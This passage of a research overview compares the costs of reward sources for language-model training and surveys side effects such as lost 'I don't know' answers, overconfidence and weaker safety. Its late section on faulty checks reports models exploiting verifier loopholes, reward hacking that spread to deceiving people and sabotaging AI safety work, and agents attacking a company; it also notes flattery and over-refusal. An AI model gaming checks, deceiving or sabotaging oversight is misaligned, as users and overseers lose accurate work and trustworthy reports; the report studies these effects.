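| Human comparisons | annotation instructions and annotator training | $0.67 (2023) to several dollars per pair; a smaller contract costs about $500,000 | new comparisons, preferably of its own answers |
| AI labels | instructions for the judge | $0.06 per pair in 2023, now far less | new labels for its own answers |
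| Verifiers | 29 hand-written checks for IF-RLVR; $200–2,000 per task for commissioned environments | almost nothing for simple checks | a new training run, and harder tasks if it solves the old ones |
| AI-graded checklists | one AI-written list per request | 0.006 H100-hours per pair | new grading, unless it trains on another model's answers |
| Expert rubrics | several experts per prompt, no published price | one verdict per criterion and answer | new verdicts, and harder prompts if it meets the old criteria |
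| Self-generated rewards | nothing | extra answers for voting, nothing extra for confidence | new votes or confidence scores, and checks for collapse |

The developer can reuse Python checks, checklists and rubrics with any model, so their cost per model falls with each new model. The developer has to buy human comparisons again if the new model writes different answers. AI labels and checklist grades also apply only to particular answers, but they are much cheaper to replace.

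Even reusable tasks become less useful as a model gets better at them. Some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a model to solve a new task at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A set of tasks bought for a small model may therefore be of little use for a larger one.

Training settings often need changing too, as Zeng and colleagues found with their ten base models. Even the program checks in the checklist reward helped one version of Qwen2.5-7B and hurt the other. Finding each adjustment may take several training runs.

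### When a cheap reward fails

A coin-toss reward is free to create and score. But training with it takes as much computation as training with a reward for correct answers, and it did not clearly improve the OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tested.

Suppose a reward costs $F$ to create and the developer uses it to train $M$ models. Each attempt costs $C$, and a share $q$ of attempts succeeds. If the developer keeps trying until every model has improved, the average cost per model is

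$$\frac{F}{M} + \frac{C}{q}$$

Take two invented rewards, each used for five models:

| | Cost to create | Cost per attempt | Attempts that succeed | Average cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | $0 | $2,000 | 1 in 10 | $20,000 |
| Reward B | $30,000 | $3,000 | 3 in 4 | $10,000 |

Reward A is free to create and cheaper to use, but it costs twice as much per improved model. If a reward never works on a model family, $q$ is zero and more attempts will not help. The formula also assumes that the developer can recognise a failure, which requires held-out tests and preferably a run with a control reward.

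Testing five rewards on ten models would take 50 runs. At 192 GPU-hours each, that is 9,600 GPU-hours, more than 12 times as much as grading all 130,000 checklist pairs. Small models need less, and checking a sample of a new model's answers before training can prevent some failed runs.

### Prices at equal quality

A fair comparison would start from one model, train it with each reward to the same quality, and add up all four costs. No published experiment seems to do this for the six rewards in the table.

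The experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closest to comparing the prices of human and AI labels at equal quality, because evaluators liked the two resulting models about equally on summaries and helpful conversation. A human label cost $0.67 and an AI label $0.06. But these prices cover only the labels, and the experiment used only one small model from 2023. Lee and colleagues also collected about 18,000 human ratings of the models' answers to find out whether the training had worked.

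In the other comparisons, the resulting models weren't equal in quality. The safety rules by Mu and colleagues needed far less human labelling than the alternative, but the model trained with them gave more unsafe answers and refused fewer safe requests. Checklists did better than the Skywork reward model on constraints and worse on AlpacaEval. Skywork was free to download, so the cost of its run excludes the preference data used to train the reward model.

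The cost of program checks is the hardest to compare with that of human preference data, because training on these checks can make a model's answers worse. Pyatkin and colleagues added a preference reward model to prevent this. The cost of their run should therefore include a share of the cost of the human comparisons used to train that reward model, but the paper doesn't report this figure.

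## Effects on truthfulness, safety and other skills

Training on a reward can change behaviour that the reward doesn't measure, and repairing the damage makes training more expensive. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen and Llama models almost stopped pointing out when a question had no answer. Other side effects were smaller. A small Qwen model kept most of its earlier skills, and most of the Qwen models in another study gave only slightly more harmful answers. In both cases, supervised training on example answers did much more damage.

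### Why a pass-or-fail reward encourages guessing

When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance whenever the model has any chance of being right. With a 20% chance, for example, a guess scores 0.2 on average and "I don't know" scores 0.

GRPO turns this difference into an update. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" seven times out of eight and guesses once. If the guess is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each "I don't know" gets −0.38. If the guess is wrong, all eight rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing. The reward can therefore make "I don't know" less likely, but never gives it a positive advantage.

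A penalty for wrong answers would change the incentive. If a wrong answer costs $c$ and "I don't know" still earns 0, a model with probability $p$ of being right gains by answering only if

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 1$, the model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong, and with $c = 3$, only when it is at least 75% sure.

### Questions that have no answer

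Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on DeepScaleR problems with a correct-answer reward and PPO. They tested the models on 600 mathematical word problems and 1,032 factual questions that have no answer, such as where all aliens are located. A third test used 246 competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. The models were instructed to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

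After training, all four models gave that reply less often on all three tests. On the word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate fell from 30% to 8%. One altered problem was to find the number erased from a list of consecutive numbers, but it no longer included the list's first number. A trained model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table shows how often each model replied "I don't know" to unanswerable questions after training.

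| Model | Word problems, ordinary training | Word problems, with 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, ordinary training | Factual questions, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The two instruction-tuned models learnt the new behaviour fastest, often within 50 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed 30% unanswerable problems before it learnt to refuse most of them.

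The remedy modestly reduced accuracy. On MATH-500, the Qwen models' scores didn't change and Llama's fell by three points. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score fell from 90% to 85%. A larger share of unanswerable problems lowered some models' scores further. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Llama's average on the mathematics tests fell from about 36% to 25%, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's stayed above 50%. Some of the loss may come from faulty training data. Shi and colleagues reviewed a sample of o3-mini's alterations and found that about 13% had failed to produce a proper unanswerable problem, so training sometimes rewarded "I don't know" for a question the model could have answered.

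The 99% on factual questions also doesn't show that the model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, because none of the questions in that test had an answer. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. Shi and colleagues measured accuracy on answerable questions only in mathematics. They also gave credit only for the exact phrase "I don't know" in a box, so a model that explained in other words why a problem had no solution got none.

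### More attempts at factual questions

A model can also become more willing to attempt answerable questions that it is likely to get wrong. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared released models on factual questions in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They measured accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are correct, the gap for that group is 0.30.

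| Model | How it learnt to reason | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | no reasoning training | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.60 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | imitation | 102 | 10.5% | 0.69 |
| RL-Reasoning-14B | reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | no reasoning training | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.59 |
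| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | imitation | 76 | 17.5% | 0.64 |
| RL-Reasoning-32B | reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no reasoning training | 480 | 27.5% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.32 |

At 32 billion parameters, the reinforcement-learning model attempted about 2,400 more questions than the instruction-tuned model but was no more accurate on the questions that all the compared models attempted. If it got a tenth of the extra questions right, users would receive about 240 more correct answers and 2,160 more wrong ones.

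Imitating DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions had the same effect on the Qwen models as reinforcement learning, so the pass-or-fail reward is not the only possible cause. Worked solutions nearly always end in an answer, so a model that imitates them has few examples of giving up. DeepSeek-R1 was also better calibrated and more accurate than DeepSeek-V3, although Tu and colleagues note that its accuracy on the newly attempted questions was modest. These comparisons are between finished models that differ in more than one stage of training, so they are weaker evidence about the reward than the before-and-after tests by Shi and colleagues.

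### Rewards for honest confidence

A developer can also have the model state how confident it is and make the reward depend on that figure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

$$R = v - (q - v)^2$$

where $v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the model's true chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is $2pq - q^2$.

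| True chance of being right | States 0% | States 20% | States 70% | States 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.45 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

In each row, the model's average reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. That average is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

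*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging over users with different risk tolerances. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if the stated confidence is above $t$, and an accepted answer earns $2(1-t)$ if right and loses $2t$ if wrong. Averaging over all $t$ from 0 to 1 gives $2qv - q^2$, which equals the reward above.

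Some other ways of scoring confidence encourage wrong answers. With a logarithmic score in place of the squared one, a model that states its true probability $p$ of being correct earns $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ on average. At $p = 0.5$ this is −0.19, less than the 0 it would earn by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this confidence reward hacking, reports that it can arise on practical datasets, and gives conditions under which a reward rules it out.

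Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model could not always be sure of its answer. They also tested the models on six other sets of questions.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, calibration error |
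|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| correct-answer reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| the same, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correct-answer reward improved calibration on HotpotQA but worsened it elsewhere. In both cases, the trained model's accuracy and calibration error add up to about 1, which suggests that it gave almost every answer with near-certain confidence. Its calibration on HotpotQA improved only because more of its answers were right. The confidence reward fixed most of this overconfidence and lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point. Using a second model worked nearly as well, but the developer then has to train and run both.

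Training on mathematics gave a similar result, with a calibration error of 0.26 under the correct-answer reward and 0.10 under the confidence reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the confidence reward by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. Damani and colleagues trained only one base model, so their results don't show how well the confidence reward works on instruction-tuned models or other model families.

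### Following constraints after mathematical training

A reward for correct mathematics does not depend on whether the model keeps to a word limit. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models lose the ability to follow such instructions. They built MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems with one to three constraints that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or ending with a given phrase. The best of the 23 reasoning models they tested, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints on only 50.7% of the problems.

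They also trained four Qwen2.5 base models on mathematics, either by imitating the solutions of QwQ-32B or by GRPO with a correct-answer reward.

| Base model | Constraints met before training | After imitation | After GRPO | Mathematics score before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 7.9% | 10.5% | 13.6 → 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 7.9% | 9.5% | 1.2 → 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 20.7 → 32.6 |
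| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 18.9 → 24.9 |

With 420 problems, a score near 10% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only the 7-billion-parameter general model clearly got worse under GRPO. The other three models' scores could not fall far, because base models follow few constraints to begin with. Adding a reward of 0.1 for separating the reasoning from the answer brought the 7-billion-parameter model back to 14.5%, but its mathematics score was 24.8, compared with 28.4 without this reward.

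Long reasoning may be part of the reason models get worse at following constraints, since it puts more text between the constraint and the answer. Fu and colleagues continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model with different limits on answer length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, the share of problems on which the model met all the constraints rose from 17.1% to 19.1%, while its mathematics score fell from 36.1 to 28.7. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, that share fell to 14.3% and the mathematics score rose to 39.8.

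When Fu and colleagues repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B's constraint score rose from 43.8% to 59.3%. But its accuracy on the problems fell from 70.0% to 63.8%, so the reminder was only a partial remedy.

This loss does not always occur in instruction-tuned models. The largest Tülu 3 model gained a point on IFEval even though its last training stage used only mathematics. Developers can also reward models for following constraints, as in IF-RLVR, but this can make the answers themselves worse.

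Reasoning models can also fail to follow instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to think in. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models followed such instructions in fewer than a quarter of cases. Without scores from before these models' reasoning training, it's unclear whether that training caused the problem.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation

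Training on a new task can erase skills the model already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets under reinforcement learning and under supervised training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with dozens of settings for each method. The reinforcement-learning runs used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no penalty for drifting from the original model. They measured forgetting on six other benchmarks, including IFEval and tests of programming and common misconceptions.

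With GRPO, scores on the other benchmarks hardly changed as the model improved at the new task. Supervised training produced similar scores on the new task but considerably damaged the old skills, most of all when the new task was mathematics. The same contrast appeared in a robot-control model that learnt to pick up a can.

Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 50% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fails the other 40%. A pass-or-fail reward strengthens both methods in proportion to how often the model uses them, so by the end of training the model would use A 83% of the time and B 17%. A model trained to imitate a teacher who always uses B would also solve the problem every time, but it would have changed far more.

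The size of such a change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, here

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the trained one. It is 0.51 for the first model in the example and 2.30 for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward leads to the perfect solution with the smallest divergence.

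They also found that the divergence on the new task predicts how much the model forgets, whichever method trained it. The fit was close for a small image-recognition network ($R^2 = 0.96$) and looser for the language models ($R^2 = 0.71$). These figures use $\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, the opposite direction from the one in the proof, but in the small network both directions predicted forgetting well.

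Two more experiments support the explanation. In the image-recognition network, supervised training on correct labels that were as close as possible to the network's existing behaviour caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the chemistry task, the team tested separately the effects of learning from the model's own answers and learning from mistakes. A method that used only the model's own correct answers caused as little forgetting as GRPO, while one that contrasted good and bad answers from other sources caused about as much as supervised training.

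The last result matters when developers apply a reward through DPO. If another model wrote the pairs of answers, as in the checklist training of Llama and OLMo, the trained model may forget more than it would from pairs of its own answers. But a model can change a lot even when it learns from its own answers, as Qwen3-1.7B did under IF-RLVR. Reinforcement learning can only find the solution nearest to the original model that satisfies the reward, and if the reward is faulty, that solution may be bad.

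Benchmark scores can also stay stable while a model loses a specific ability. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became much less likely to say "I don't know". Shenfeld and colleagues trained a smaller version of this model in *RL's Razor*, but none of their six benchmarks is designed to test for this change.

### Harmful requests

Instruction-tuned models have usually learnt to refuse requests for help with crimes or violence, but further training can weaken this habit even if the new data is harmless. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 models on 1,418 harmful requests before and after RLVR on mathematics or programming. On average, the share of answers that a classifier labelled harmful fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR, while it rose by 24.8 points in two models trained to imitate worked solutions.

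Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR preserves safety, but their results for individual models are less reassuring when weighted by the number of requests in each test.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 60% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 60% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26% | 29% |
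| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, programming | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 15% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 10% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | imitation (OpenThinker) | 10% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | imitation (s1.1) | 10% | 44% |

The average share of harmful answers fell only because of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that had answered most harmful requests before RLVR. In the other four RLVR runs, the share rose by 0.6 to 4.0 points. The four-point rise in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is too large to be due to chance, given the number of requests. RLVR was still far safer than imitation, but it made instruction-tuned models somewhat less safe. All the models are from one family.

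The paper also proves that safety cannot change if it is statistically independent of success at the task. Suppose a model has two styles of answer and uses each half the time. Style A is safe 90% of the time and style B 50%, so 70% of the model's answers are safe. An ideal update multiplies the weight of each style by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is the style's success rate and $\beta$ is the strength of the drift penalty. If both styles succeed equally often, their weights stay equal and safety stays at 70%. If style A succeeds 60% of the time and style B 80%, with $\beta = 0.2$, the model will use style B 73% of the time and 61% of its answers will be safe.

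The proof treats each prompt separately, so under its assumptions a reward on mathematics problems cannot affect the answers to harmful requests. A real model uses the same parameters for both, so training on one kind of prompt can change its answers to the other. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens.

Reasoning models write much more text before answering, and Tu and colleagues warn that this text can contain private details from the prompt or unsafe material. A test of final answers can miss this problem. The risk is greatest when users can read the reasoning.

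### Misconduct learnt from faulty checks

Some loopholes in a verifier have limited effects. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025), models trained on multiple-choice medical questions gave the answer before doing any reasoning, or put their reasoning outside the required markers. The paper proposes adding terms to the reward to prevent this.

Learning to cheat on one kind of task can lead to worse behaviour on others. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, a model learnt to exploit faulty checks in programming tasks after researchers gave it information about how to do so. The model then also behaved badly in unrelated tests, including by deceiving people and sabotaging work on AI safety. Ordinary preference-based safety training improved its behaviour in conversation, but some of the misconduct remained on longer tasks.

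As one remedy, Anthropic told the model during training that exploiting the checks was acceptable. The model kept exploiting them but showed much less of the wider misconduct, probably because cheating with permission does not teach a model to break rules in general. Fixing the checks removes the cause, but a developer may not find every loophole before training.

Exploiting an evaluation can also harm people outside it, as OpenAI's August 2026 report on its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face documents.

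### Other families and preference training

The loss of "I don't know" answers is the best supported of these effects across families, because Shi and colleagues measured it before and after training in Qwen and Llama, including an instruction-tuned model from each. The rise in attempted questions appears in Qwen and DeepSeek models, but without the same control over training. The before-and-after results on calibration, MathIF and harmful requests all come from Qwen. Anthropic used its own models in its study, so the results don't show how readily cheating spreads in other families.

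Training on human preferences can teach a model to flatter users and write unnecessarily long answers, because people may prefer answers that agree with them or are longer, and the reward model is trained on their choices. A program that checks only a final number doesn't reward flattery, but an AI judge may also reward it. Training on AI labels and rubrics also led to longer answers.

Preference training can cause some of the same side effects. In the checklist experiments, labels from the Skywork reward model lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score, so mathematics training is not the only kind that can weaken constraint following. Tu and colleagues write that reduced abstention and poor calibration also arise under preference training. In OpenAI's experiment, by contrast, human safety labels made the model refuse too many safe requests.

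None of the experiments on unanswerable questions, calibration or forgetting trained the same starting model on human preferences for comparison, so they show what a correctness reward can damage but not whether preference training would have done less damage.
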